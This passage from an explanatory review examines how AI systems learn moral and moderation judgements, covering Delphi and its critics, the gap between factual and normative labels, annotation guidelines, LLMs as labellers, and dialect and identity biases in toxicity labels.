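The papers give examples of Delphi's inconsistent judgements but don't report how often they occur. Delphi accepted practising drums at 12:15pm but called it "rude" at 12:30pm. It returned "cruel" for torturing a cat "in secret" but "okay" for doing so "if others don't see it". It called genocide "okay" if it "creates jobs". Visitors to the website found more examples. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi accepted spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children but not $15 billion.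 Racist and pro-genocide answers also circulated, and the institute added a disclaimer within days.

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that small changes of wording now have limited effect on the moral judgements of newer language models. Changing the point of view, or the order in which the model gives its verdict and explanation, still shifts whom it blames, mostly in borderline cases.

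### Adding explicit rules

The 2025 paper also presents a hybrid system that combines Delphi with written rules. The idea comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that patterns could be found in many people's moral judgements. He later argued that principles of justice must correct those judgements. The rules draw on ten principles from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as not killing and not causing pain.

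Given "mass genocide for greater good", which Delphi alone rated neutral, the system does the following:

1. It paraphrases the sentence and splits it into parts, such as "mass genocide" and "achieve a greater good".
2. Delphi rates the sentence, the paraphrases and the parts.
3. Another model lists likely causes and effects of the event, and the system uses these to apply Gert's rules, which give ratings of their own.
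4. The system marks pairs of ratings that contradict each other, drops some ratings to reduce the conflict, and takes a majority vote of the rest.

In step 4, each rating *i* has a weight *w<sub>i</sub>*, and *x<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the system keeps the rating and 0 if it drops it. The system maximises the sum of *w<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>* plus one point for each conflicting pair in which it drops at least one rating. Delphi's ratings of the full sentence and its paraphrases have a weight of 3, while parts and rules have a weight of 1. In a simplified version of the genocide case, Delphi's neutral rating (weight 3) conflicts with one negative paraphrase (weight 3) and three negative rules (weight 1 each). Keeping all five scores 9. Dropping the neutral rating leaves 6 and adds 4 for the resolved conflicts, which scores 10. The system therefore drops the neutral rating, and the final answer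 is negative.

The hybrid was 3.7 points more accurate than Delphi on strongly charged queries from the website and 2.0 points less accurate on the Norm Bank. It also lets a person see which rule or rating produced an answer and change it. But the correct answers to the charged queries were majority votes of five annotators, so the experiment shows that rules can bring a model closer to majority opinion. Rawls instead meant principles of justice to correct the majority when it is unjust.

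### Items that are not moral judgements

Talat, Blix and colleagues argue in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022) that a model of this kind is "unsafe at any accuracy". Most of their objections would apply even if Delphi matched its annotators perfectly. The 2022 Delphi paper responds to the first version of their critique, which they posted in November 2021.

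The first objection is that Delphi's data mix moral judgements with other kinds. Delphi returned "it's bad" for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which is unwise but not unethical. It returned "you shouldn't" for drinking coffee both "if you're Mormon" and "if you're pregnant", although one concerns a religious rule and the other health. The word "should" is also ambiguous. Whether you should do your homework may depend on what you want, what you are trying to achieve or what the rules require, and only the last of these could be an ethical question.

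The 2025 paper defends a broad collection by citing work in moral psychology that finds no coherent line between moral and conventional norms. That is a fair defence of including rules such as not talking loudly in a library, but not of including soy milk, which has nothing to do with either kind of norm. Social Chemistry's workers had labelled each rule as morality, social norm, advice or plain fact, but Delphi's training used only the action, the situation and the judgement. The objection still stands, though developers could largely meet it by keeping those labels.

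The same confusion could affect a model of respect. "Drivers should keep their hands on the wheel when an officer approaches" is mainly safety advice. A model that learned it alongside "drivers should be polite" might rate a nervous driver as disrespectful for reaching for a licence.

### Missing context

Delphi's inputs are fragments such as "stealing money if you are bored", which don't specify who is acting or what else is going on. Talat and colleagues point to an experiment in which people resolved moral dilemmas differently in virtual reality than on paper. They also doubt that anyone can list in advance the details a given judgement will need.

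Jiang and colleagues' counter-evidence is the test with 259 situations, where added context usually moved Delphi's answer in the right direction. But that only shows that Delphi can use context the user thinks to supply. Several of its creators later worked on getting the missing details. In *ClarifyDelphi*, Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues (2022) concede that Delphi's judgements come "in isolation" and train a second model to ask a question first. For "offering someone a cup of coffee", a good question is who the person is, since they could be a colleague or a toddler.

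During training, the system generates two possible answers to each question, one that should strengthen the original judgement and one that should weaken it. For each answer, Delphi then gives probabilities for "bad", "okay" and "good". The more the two sets of probabilities differ, the larger the reward for the question. Human evaluators found this method's questions relevant and informative more often than those from the alternatives.

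ClarifyDelphi is a partial answer at best. A question earns a reward only if the answers change Delphi's output, so the system will not learn to ask about a detail that matters to people but makes no difference to Delphi. Pyatkin and colleagues had five people write a question for each of 6,425 situations, and at least two of the five questions were identical in only 10% of situations. Some of the variety was just wording. For "tipping people decently", for example, three of the five asked about the service. Still, the variety supports the suspicion that there is no fixed list of relevant details.

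### Averaging opinions

Talat and colleagues say it is a mistake to treat moral judgements like a crowd's guesses of an ox's weight. The average guess can come very close to the true weight, which anyone can check, but moral questions have no such measurable answer. Their example is prejudice against Roma people, which most of the population holds in some parts of Europe. A model trained on judgements from those places could learn the prejudice and present it as common sense. Talat and colleagues add that moral standards change through argument, as with slavery and homosexuality, so a record of opinion at one time can't replace the debate.

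Jiang and colleagues reply without taking a side on whether objective moral truths exist. They say people who believe in such truths could see averaging as a way to approach them, much as many guesses at the number of marbles in a jar average out near the right number. People who don't believe in them could see the average as a first sketch of the morality humans have constructed.

The marble analogy fails for widespread prejudice, where the objection is strongest. Suppose each guess is the true number, plus an error *b* that everybody shares, plus an individual error. Averaging thousands of guesses cancels the individual errors but not *b*, and a widespread prejudice is a shared error like *b*. Jiang and colleagues accept that crowds have shared prejudices, which is why they also want rules.

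Jiang and colleagues have a better answer to a related argument from Talat and colleagues, who claim that conflicting judgements are useless for building a moral standard because the result would contradict itself. Jiang and colleagues reply that moral philosophers normally begin with conflicting judgements. In the method Rawls called reflective equilibrium, people revise both their principles and their judgements until the two fit together. So disagreement in the data doesn't, in principle, prevent anyone from building a moral standard from it. But Delphi doesn't carry out this kind of revision, as its creators acknowledge, so the objection to averaging still applies to it.

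### Reports and verdicts

Jiang and colleagues call Delphi descriptive, meaning that it predicts what people think is right, not what is right. Talat and colleagues reply that a moral judgement is a claim about how things ought to be, so a system that produces such judgements is prescriptive, whatever its makers intend.

The reply compares Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has asked people in many countries about their moral views since 1981. The survey publishes what most people in a country think without endorsing it. Jiang and colleagues say that treating Delphi's answers as binding "requires additional arguments", which they don't offer. They also warn against using Delphi for advice.

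The comparison to a survey is sound for the Norm Bank but not for the website. A survey result includes a population, a date and a percentage, while a website answer such as "it's wrong" includes none of these. The 2022 paper gives "people think abandoning babies is bad" as an example of a descriptive statement and "abandoning babies is bad" as a prescriptive one. Delphi's answers are prescriptive in form. Some uses go further than answering questions. The researchers had Delphi choose between possible next sentences of a story to make the story more moral, so its scores determined what was written.

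Talat and colleagues go too far, however, in saying that giving a moral judgement is normative "regardless of context". A guidebook that says "eating with the left hand is rude here" reports a custom, and readers know it. Delphi could make this equally clear by answering "about 70% of a group of mostly white, educated American crowd workers would call this okay". The 2022 paper lists answers that show the spread of opinion as future work. The objection therefore applies to Delphi as released, but not to every model that predicts moral opinion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise links the criticism to how Delphi's makers presented it, as a future source of moral judgement and not only as a description of its data.

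Talat and colleagues also worry about responsibility. A crowd worker can explain and defend a judgement, but no particular person answers for a new verdict that a model assembles from thousands of judgements. Jiang and colleagues agree that humans should decide whether and how to use such output. That makes the user responsible for using the verdict, but the user still has no one to question about it.

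### From "most annotators approve" to "this is acceptable"

Written out in full, the reasoning behind a verdict such as "it's okay" looks like this:

1. Most annotators who judged acts like A approved of them.
2. The annotators are a fair sample of group G.
3. So most people in G approve of A.
4. Whatever most people in G approve of is acceptable.
5. So A is acceptable.

Researchers can check statements 1 and 2 with data. Statement 2 is doubtful for almost any G, because Jiang and colleagues describe the annotators as mainly educated, white crowd workers in the United States, and different groups often label the same item differently. Statement 3 is still only about opinion, and it doesn't establish a social norm in Bicchieri's sense, which also requires beliefs about what others do and expect.

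The conclusion doesn't follow without statement 4, the extra premise. More annotators can't support that premise, because their labels are evidence of what people approve of, not of whether approval determines what is right.

The premise is more plausible for some subjects than for others. A greeting is acceptable mostly because a group accepts it. Delphi called kissing on the cheek "normal" in France and "rude" in Vietnam, and it is hard to see what could make such answers right other than the customs of the two countries. Even here, G must be the right group. Delphi also called eating with the left hand in India "normal", which fits American customs but not Indian ones. The premise looks false when an act harms people or denies them rights, as in the example of the Roma. Someone could weaken it and treat majority approval only as evidence of what is acceptable, but would then need some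 reason to think that the majority doesn't share a prejudice. A community could also agree to let the majority decide, as in a vote. Delphi's annotators never held such a vote, and Talat and colleagues call the result "populism without democracy".

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) separates some of these steps. It asks language models both "Is it right to report?" and "Do people report?", which distinguishes approval of reporting from its frequency. But it treats the answer to the first question both as a judgement of what society approves and as the model's own ethical stance. Statement 4 would connect the two, but the paper does not state it.

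Suppose that 80 out of 100 annotators think it acceptable for an officer to call a driver "bro", and that the 20 who object come from the neighbourhoods where officers make most of their stops. The answer "it's okay" depends on the premise that the 80 are entitled to decide how officers address the 20. A police department could reasonably hold instead that the people officers stop most often should decide what counts as respectful, and the same 100 labels would then support the opposite answer.

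## Experiments comparing labels for facts with labels for rule violations

Suppose a police department has decided whose standard of respect applies and has written a rule that officers must not use informal titles, bark orders or mock a driver. To train a model that finds breaches in transcripts, the department still needs labelled sentences. It can collect factual labels by asking annotators whether each sentence contains an informal title, a barked order or mockery, and then count any "yes" as a breach. Or it can collect normative labels by showing annotators the rule and asking whether the officer broke it.

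Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that the two kinds of label often disagree, although they should match because the rule forbids only those three things. According to *Study*, an MIT News article by Zewe, the team noticed the mismatch while collecting data for a different project, on how models can justify their predictions.

### One code, two questions

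The researchers invented four codes, modelled on real ones. Each code lists three features, and an item breaks the code if it has any of them.

| Setting | What the code forbids | Extra violations from the factual question |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing in an office or school | High skin exposure; text, graphics or images; short shorts or a short skirt | Under 8 points |
| School meals | High sugar content; a significant amount of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 points |
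| Dogs in an apartment building | Large size; poor grooming; aggressive appearance | 15 to 20 points |
| Comments on an online forum | Negative remarks about race, gender, religion and similar traits; threats; obscene language | Under 8 points |

Each setting had 2,000 items, photographs in the first three and short texts in the last. Twenty people labelled every item in each condition. In the factual condition, people said whether the item had each of the three features, without seeing the code, and the researchers counted a violation if a person said yes to any of them. In the normative condition, people read the code, said whether the item violated it, and then marked which features justified their answer. Nobody worked in both conditions for the same setting. The 3,373 participants lived in the United States or Canada and worked through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small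 online tasks.

An item's score is the percentage of its 20 labellers whose answers amounted to a violation. In all four settings, the average score was higher in the factual condition, by the amounts in the table. If we ignore direction, scores differed by about 10 points for clothing and comments and 20 points for meals and dogs. The figures in the table are the better guide, because two groups of 20 people would differ somewhat by chance even if they answered the same question.

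The researchers also tested each item separately. The share of items whose labels differed significantly between conditions ranged from 3.5% for comments to 37.8% for meals. The significance threshold was 5%, so chance alone could produce a share as small as the one for comments. The evidence that labels for comments shifted at all comes from the average over 2,000 comments. A test with 20 people in each condition detects only large differences. If 10 labellers find a violation in one condition and 17 in the other, the difference is significant, but a difference between 10 and 13 is not. The 37.8% for meals therefore probably leaves out many smaller shifts.

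Most of the disagreement was over borderline items. People agree that a suit and tie doesn't break the dress code, but they differ over how short a skirt must be to count as "short". Balagopalan and colleagues called an item contested if at least 20% of its factual labels differed from the others. Among contested meals, 63.3% had significantly different labels in the two conditions. Comments were an exception, with significant differences for 4.9% of uncontested comments and 3.5% of all comments.

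### Mistakes that add up

The difference between the two kinds of label may come from the step that combines three answers into one judgement. Suppose an item has none of the forbidden features, but a labeller marks each feature by mistake 10% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of making no mistake is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. If any marked feature counts as a violation, about 27% of such items will be wrongly flagged. A labeller who answers a single question about the rule has only one chance to make such a mistake.

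This can't fully explain the gap, because the gap existed before the researchers combined the answers. Labellers marked 11 of the 12 features in the four codes more often in the factual condition than in the normative one. People who knew the code were less willing to say that a dog was large or that it broke the rule.

Combining the answers widens the gap. If knowing the rule lowers the chance of a mistaken mark by 3 points per feature, from 10% to 7%, the share of innocent items flagged falls by more than 7 points, from 27% to about 20%.

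### Possible explanations

The researchers ran a third condition to test whether the labels differed because people in the normative condition knew more about the situation. An outfit that shows little skin for a nightclub, for example, may show a lot for an office. In the third condition, people again answered only about features but were told what the judgement was for, such as whether a meal was "healthy and wholesome". Their labels still differed significantly from the normative ones. For meals and dogs, adding the context made no significant difference to the factual labels. For comments, telling people that the judgement was about whether the text was "respectful" increased the share of items whose labels differed from the normative ones from about 4% to 10%. This increase is a warning for anyone who collects ratings of respect, although the study doesn't explain it.

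Labellers who judged whether items complied with a code gave much the same answers as those who judged whether items violated it, even though people often choose differently when a question stresses losses instead of gains. Asking about the features before the verdict also made no significant difference. Question order had mattered in a 1970 study by Simon and Mahan, in which jurors were less likely to find a defendant guilty if they had first estimated how likely it was that the defendant had committed the act. The checks on wording and order both used only a sample of the items, so they rule out large effects better than small ones.

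The remaining explanation, which Balagopalan and colleagues suggest but did not test, is that people may weigh a false accusation more heavily than a missed violation. Suppose a labeller thinks a feature is present with probability *p*, and let *a* and *m* measure how bad it is to say yes wrongly and to say no wrongly. Saying yes is the better choice when *pm* > (1 − *p*)*a*, or *p* > *a*/(*a* + *m*). In a purely factual task the two errors may be equally bad, so the labeller says yes above 0.5. If a false accusation seems three times as bad as a missed violation, the threshold rises to 0.75. Someone who is 60% sure that a skirt is short would then call it short in the factual condition but wouldn't call it a violation.

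This would explain why contested items shifted most, and why people also marked fewer features when they knew the code. It fits the pattern across settings less well, because wrongly accusing a person over their clothes or words seems worse than wrongly rejecting a plate of food, yet the gap was larger for meals. Borderline cases may have been more common among the meals.

People may also interpret a rule in light of its purpose. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, gave 115 people cases in which the text and the purpose of a rule could conflict. In one, a restaurant bans dogs to prevent disturbance, and a blind customer arrives with a well-trained guide dog. Both text and purpose affected people's and language models' answers about whether a rule had been broken. A labeller might similarly excuse a large but calm dog because the pet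 code exists to keep a building peaceful. But that labeller could still mark the dog as large, so purpose alone doesn't easily explain the lower feature counts.

### Effects on trained models

To see whether the difference carries over to models, Balagopalan and colleagues trained one set on the factual labels and another on the normative labels. They used ResNet-50 for images and ALBERT for text, both small by today's standards. Each model learned to predict the verdict and the three features together. They then tested both sets of models on items held back from training, treating the normative labels as correct.

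The models trained on factual labels were less accurate in all four settings, and they flagged more items that the normative labellers had passed. Accuracy on comments varied a good deal between training runs, so the gap there is less certain. For comparison, the researchers also deliberately damaged the training data. Switching from normative to factual labels reduced accuracy about as much as adding 20 to 40% label noise or removing 50 to 95% of the data used for training and tuning.

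The comparison with noise shows how large the problem is, but unlike random noise, the errors from factual labels are mostly in the same direction, as they would be if all annotators shared a prejudice. A developer who collected more factual labels would therefore get a model that was more reliably too harsh.

Developers rarely publish the questions they ask labellers, so it is hard to know how many real systems have this problem. Balagopalan and colleagues suspect that using factual labels for normative decisions is standard practice. Their examples include the Perspective API, which is used to moderate comments, and systems that check clothing on construction sites or supervise online exams. They recommend that developers publish their labelling questions, or at least disclose when a model was trained on factual labels and warn that it may do worse at judging violations. The simplest precaution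 they propose for users of such a model is to test it on normative labels from the setting where it will be used. Zewe reports that the team also wanted to try fine-tuning a model trained on factual labels with a small number of normative ones.

### Which labels are right

Anyone who calls the extra violations "false positives" assumes that the normative labels are correct. Balagopalan and colleagues argue that a system meant to automate human judgement should match the judgements people make when they know a rule is at stake. But they leave open whether people should settle the facts first and then apply the rule mechanically.

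The mechanical approach has some merit. If most people who have no rule in mind call a dog large, and the code bans large dogs, then the lenient labellers have arguably bent the code. Factual labels are also easier to reuse. If the landlord drops the ban on large dogs, the labels for grooming and aggression remain valid, while the old verdicts don't. But people who write a code usually expect other people to enforce it with some leniency, so a model that applies it mechanically could be harsher than anyone intended. I expect most drivers and officers would object to the harsher model, but the experiments can't settle this, because the codes were invented and nobody had lived under them or enforced them.

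Another limit is that the codes were simple. The researchers avoided features that depend on a person's intentions, such as "sexually provocative" clothing. Rules about respect often include such features, since whether an officer is mocking a driver depends partly on what the officer means. The researchers also chose items in which at least one forbidden feature was arguably present. An ordinary collection would contain more clear cases, so the share of items with different labels would probably be lower. The Mechanical Turk workers had nothing at stake and no experience of enforcing the codes. The team told Zewe that they hoped to repeat the study with experts such as doctors or lawyers.

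Zewe's article suggests that models trained on factual labels could lead to higher bail or longer sentences. The experiments offer little support for that. COMPAS, the best-known tool for predicting reoffending, relies on records of rearrest. Those records have serious problems of their own, but they don't come from labellers who didn't know the rule.

### Personal views and written guidelines

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* that anyone who builds a data set should decide in advance whether to collect annotators' own views (the descriptive approach) or have annotators apply one written standard (the prescriptive approach). Balagopalan and colleagues use "descriptive" differently, to refer to factual labels. A researcher who studies how opinions about hate speech vary needs the descriptive approach, while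 a company that enforces a content policy needs the prescriptive one. Röttger and colleagues complain that most data sets do neither properly, so their labels mix policy with personal opinion.

An experiment with 60 Mechanical Turk workers in the United Kingdom illustrated the contrast. The workers were randomly divided into three groups of 20, and every group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

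| Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | A one-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' κ measures how far agreement exceeds chance. It equals (*P* − *P<sub>e</sub>*)/(1 − *P<sub>e</sub>*), where *P* is the observed agreement and *P<sub>e</sub>* is the agreement expected by chance. In the group that gave personal views, *P<sub>e</sub>* works out to about 0.67, so their observed agreement of 0.74 was only a fifth of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

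The group given a short definition answered the same question as the group given detailed guidelines, but its members agreed with each other no more than people who gave their personal views. The detail of the guidelines, not the request to be objective, evidently increased agreement. A police department that asked annotators to apply the rule "officers must be courteous" would probably get their personal ideas of courtesy.

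The size of the effect depends on the posts. Röttger and colleagues chose only posts on which three earlier annotators had split two to one, so agreement without guidelines would be higher on a random sample. Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since 20 people can consistently apply a bad guideline. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech data sets, points out that the values of the researchers who write a guideline still influence its categories.

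The two distinctions cut across each other, as four questions about a traffic stop illustrate:

| | Left to the annotator | Fixed by a guideline |
|---|---|---|
| **About a fact** | "Does the officer sound rude to you?" | "Does the officer use a title from this list?" |
| **About a violation** | "Did the officer break the rule to be courteous?" | "Did the officer break the rule against using titles from this list?" |

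Röttger and colleagues varied the guidelines given to annotators, while Balagopalan and colleagues varied whether the labels were factual or normative. Balagopalan and colleagues say that both of Röttger's approaches ask about facts, because neither asks whether someone broke a policy. That distinction seems too neat, because "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" sounds a lot like a question about a violation to anyone who knows that websites ban hate speech. Neither experiment tested all four combinations of guidelines and label type, so we don't know whether detailed guidelines would shrink the gap between factual and normative labels. They might, since the gap is widest where words such as "large" and "short" leave the most room for interpretation.

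### Language models as labellers

Developers now often use language models for this work, and some of these models take the moderation policy as input, as *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) describes. Experiments from 2026 test contrasts similar to both of these but do not repeat either exactly.

Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, tested whether a written definition changes how a model labels posts. Definitions differ a lot between data sets. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (2026), a plain-language summary of the work, gives the example of "you are awful at this", which may be toxic in an online game but isn't hate speech, because it targets no protected group. Nine models labelled posts from five data sets, first with only the category's name and then with the data set's own definition. Average accuracy rose from 80.3% to 82.0%. Across all the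 prompts tested, including ones with examples, extra guidance corrected only 34.8% of the models' initial errors.

This resembles the human group that got a short definition and went on disagreeing. The definitions did affect the models' labels, however. When Casanova and colleagues supplied a definition from the wrong data set, narrow definitions of hate speech made the models flag too few posts, and a broad definition of gaming toxicity made them flag too many. The models' stated confidence stayed between 85% and 91% throughout, so it could not be used to tell that the definition was wrong. All nine models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may follow definitions more closely.

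*Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) reports the experiment most like Balagopalan's in structure. GPT-4.1 scored texts from 0 to 10 on six features, such as offensive wording and approval of harm, without seeing any rule. Fixed formulas then turned the scores into verdicts on three criteria. For example, a text broke the criterion on surface wording if its score for offensive wording was above 2. Four other models read each criterion and gave a verdict directly.

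When judging surface wording, the models gave harsher verdicts directly than the ones built from features, the opposite of the human result. They often flagged mild, joking or quoted language that the criterion exempted. On texts from Civil Comments, the collection that also supplied Balagopalan's forum comments, their direct verdicts matched the feature-based ones only 57 to 63% of the time. The comparison is imperfect because the model that scored the features gave none of the direct verdicts.

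Zhang and colleagues also had five people with a background in language research judge 200 of the texts directly. Their majority verdict matched the feature-based one for 82% of texts on surface wording, 84% on harmful intent and 98% on usable instructions for causing harm. Combining features with logic came fairly close to human judgement. One likely reason is that the features were scores rather than yes-or-no answers. A threshold of 2 lets a single mild swear word pass, as a lenient labeller would. Balagopalan's factual labels had no such margin, and developers who want to keep factual labels could try adding one.

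*Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) reports another kind of leniency. Six language models judged whether conversations with an AI system broke any of 57 rules simplified from OpenAI's published specification for its models. Each model judged every rule in a separate request, then all 57 in a single request. For 65 to 79% of the rules, depending on the model, the violation rate differed significantly between the two methods, and it was almost always lower when the model judged all the rules together. In one conversation, the AI system said that melatonin is generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that this broke the rule against giving regulated advice when given that rule alone, but found no violation when given the full set. This leniency appeared even though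 language models portray norm enforcement as more punitive than people do, according to *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026).

With all 57 rules, a model's overall verdict contradicted its separate verdicts in 40 to 80% of conversations, compared with 10 to 30% for sets of two rules. Small mistakes could explain part of this increase. A model that wrongly found a violation in 2% of separate requests, with independent errors, would flag 68% of conversations that broke no rules at least once across 57 requests. But as with the 11 features, the verdicts on single rules had also shifted. When a model had to list a verdict for each rule before giving an overall one, the overall verdict almost always followed from the list, but the listed verdicts differed from the model's separate answers.

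The models were only asked about violations, so the study doesn't show whether they would treat a purely factual question differently. But its results mean that a department could get different numbers of breaches from the same model and transcripts, depending on whether it submitted its rules one at a time or all at once. Requiring a verdict on every rule didn't reliably fix this, since it made three of the six models more consistent and two less consistent.

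## Studies of how labels differ with who gives them

Labels can change with the wording of a question and with who answers it. When annotators overlook the same things, the resulting errors may harm the groups that moderation is meant to protect. Researchers first documented this for dialect.

### Dialect bias in toxicity labels

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined two collections of tweets that crowd workers had labelled for abuse, one of about 25,000 tweets and one of about 100,000. A program used each tweet's vocabulary to estimate how likely it was to be in African American English (AAE), a set of dialects common among Black Americans but not unique to them. The higher this estimate, the more likely workers were to have labelled the tweet "offensive" in the smaller collection (a correlation of 0.42) or "abusive" in the larger one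 (0.35).

Those correlations don't prove bias, because the AAE tweets in the collections could have been ruder. The smaller collection came from a search for terms in a database of hate speech. But classifiers trained on the labels widened the gap. Among tweets that the workers had judged inoffensive, the classifier trained on the smaller collection flagged 46.3% of those in AAE as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in English associated with White speakers. When Sap and colleagues ran it on a separate collection of 56 million tweets, it rated AAE tweets as offensive about twice as often (38.7% against 18.5%). The gap was smaller but in the same direction when they compared Twitter users by the race they had reported in a survey (20.0% against 13.5%). Reading these last two results as bias requires assuming, as Sap and colleagues do, that the average tweet is equally inoffensive in both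 dialects.

This bias can occur even when a text doesn't mention a group, unlike false alarms on identity words such as "gay". The Perspective API gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%, although speakers of African American English understand both as harmless. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five Twitter data sets and found bias in the same direction in all five.

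Sap and colleagues tested whether labels depended on what annotators knew about the writer by collecting new ratings of 1,351 tweets. One group of workers saw only the text, another also saw the tweet's likely dialect, and a third was told to consider the writer's likely race. Among workers who saw only the text, 42.5% of answers about tweets in African American English were "yes, this could offend someone". The figure fell to 33.1% when workers saw the dialect and 30.1% when they were told to consider race. The share who found the tweets offensive to themselves fell from 26.9% to 18.0% when they were told to consider race, but the smaller drop for dialect wasn't significant.

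The wording of the tweets was identical in all three groups, so the original labels partly reflected a guess about who was speaking. The lower figures aren't necessarily correct. Some workers may have applied the norms of the writer's community, while others may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. About three quarters of the workers were White.

Later systems have similar problems. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, are on average 4% less accurate on texts in African American English and often favour mainstream White English. The toxicity filters that developers use to clean training text also remove a disproportionate amount of text in the dialect.

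### Annotators' beliefs

Sap and several of the same colleagues then studied which annotators give which labels. For *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta et al., 2021), they had 641 people in the United States rate how offensive and racist 15 posts were. Five posts expressed anti-Black views, five were harmless and written in AAE, and five contained swearing. Participants also answered questions about their politics and beliefs, including a standard scale of racist beliefs.

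People who scored higher on that scale rated the anti-Black posts as much less racist (a correlation of −0.57) and the AAE posts as slightly more racist (0.09). Reviews such as *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) report these findings side by side, but the first is much larger. The squared correlations, which measure shared variation, are about 33% for the anti-Black posts and less than 1% for the AAE posts. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, and conservatives rated AAE posts as more offensive and more racist. The link between racist beliefs and finding AAE offensive just missed statistical significance.

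The annotators' race mattered less than the researchers had predicted. Black participants rated the anti-Black posts as somewhat more offensive than White participants did (3.85 against 3.59 out of 5), but the two groups' ratings of posts in AAE didn't differ significantly. Recruiting more Black annotators might therefore not be enough to fix dialect bias.

Sap and colleagues also compared the ratings with scores from the Perspective API. For anti-Black posts, the scores correlated more strongly with racism ratings from people who scored high on racist beliefs (0.29) than from people who scored low (0.17). The difference was not quite statistically significant, and they call this part of their work a pilot.

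### Members of the targeted group and outsiders

A more direct approach is to ask the people a comment is about. *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) collected labels for 6,822 posts about eight groups: Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, Mexican and Muslim people, LGBTQ+ people, and women. The posts came from a collection of machine-generated statements, and the researchers used GPT-4o to place many of them in invented Reddit conversations. Three members of the group and three outsiders rated how toxic each post would be to that group on a scale from 1 to 5, and a score above 3 counted as toxic.

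Insiders and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Suvarna and colleagues call it "missed harm" when only the insiders found a post toxic, and "amplified harm" when only the outsiders did. Amplified harm was more common overall, including for posts about Black people and especially for posts about women, LGBTQ+ people and Jewish people. Missed harm was more common for posts about Asian people. The two errors were closer to equally common for posts about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people.

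Some of the 27.5% must be due to chance because each panel has only three people. Suppose 70% of insiders and 70% of outsiders would call a certain post toxic. A majority of three calls it toxic with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or about 0.78, so two such panels disagree about 34% of the time even though the groups have the same views. Chance would produce missed and amplified harm equally often, so the lopsided results are better evidence of a real difference than the total is.

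The question was also harder for outsiders, who had to guess how somebody else would react, while insiders could consult their own reactions. Amplified harm may resemble the mistake of the Oregon landlords, who misjudged what other landlords would accept. It doesn't show that outsiders were themselves offended.

Suvarna and colleagues also fine-tuned the language model LLaMA-3.1-8B on different sets of labels and tested each version against insiders' labels for 669 other posts. Without fine-tuning, the model matched the insiders' labels 64.3% of the time. This rose to 72.3% with training on outsiders' labels, 74.9% with a majority vote of everyone, and 75.2% with insiders' labels. Most of the improvement therefore came from having any human labels for this kind of post. The 0.3-point difference between insiders' labels and the combined vote amounts to two posts, and the test favoured insiders'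 labels because it treated insiders as correct. Suvarna and colleagues nonetheless recommend insiders' labels as the gold standard for detecting toxicity.

### Reclaimed slurs and disagreement inside communities

Two of the *ModelCitizens* researchers, including Chance, have since questioned that recommendation. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) studied reclaimed slurs, words that a targeted group has taken over as a sign of pride or friendship. The researchers recruited 21 people through networks for Black, queer and female AI researchers. Six to nine people labelled 100 posts for each of three slurs: the n-word, the f-word for gay men and the b-word for women. All annotators belonged to a community that has reclaimed the word they labelled.

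The annotators still disagreed widely. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which, like Fleiss' κ, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On whether a moderation system should report a post, α was between 0.17 and 0.20 for the three words when annotators imagined that the author belonged to the community. On whether a post was derogatory, it was between 0.19 and 0.33. In interviews with seven of the annotators, one trans person said that they didn't reclaim the f-word because they saw it as belonging to gay men who are not trans, a view that membership in the LGBTQ+ community alone would not predict.

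Chance and colleagues treat the disagreement as a sign of real differences in experience, but some of it has simpler causes. Annotators saw only the text of each post, and one took a tweet about wanting "a lemonade moment" as a reference to Beyoncé while another thought it was nonsense. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 papers, also cites work in which annotators contradicted their own answers about 25% of the time. Chance and colleagues acknowledge that 21 people from AI research networks can't represent whole communities, but their study is enough to show that recruiting insiders doesn't guarantee a single answer.

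The author's identity mattered a great deal for one word. The researchers measured the average gap between the share of annotators who would report a post and the Perspective API's score for attacks on identity. For the n-word, the gap was 0.42 when annotators imagined a Black author and 0.14 when they imagined an author who wasn't Black. Perspective scores the text alone, and its scores for this word fit the assumption that an outsider wrote it. For the f-word, the gaps were almost equal (0.31 for an insider and 0.30 for an outsider), and for the b-word, the scores fit an insider slightly better (0.18 against 0.22). A single rule for "reclaimed slurs" would therefore suit some of these words badly.

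### Which facts about a person predict their labels

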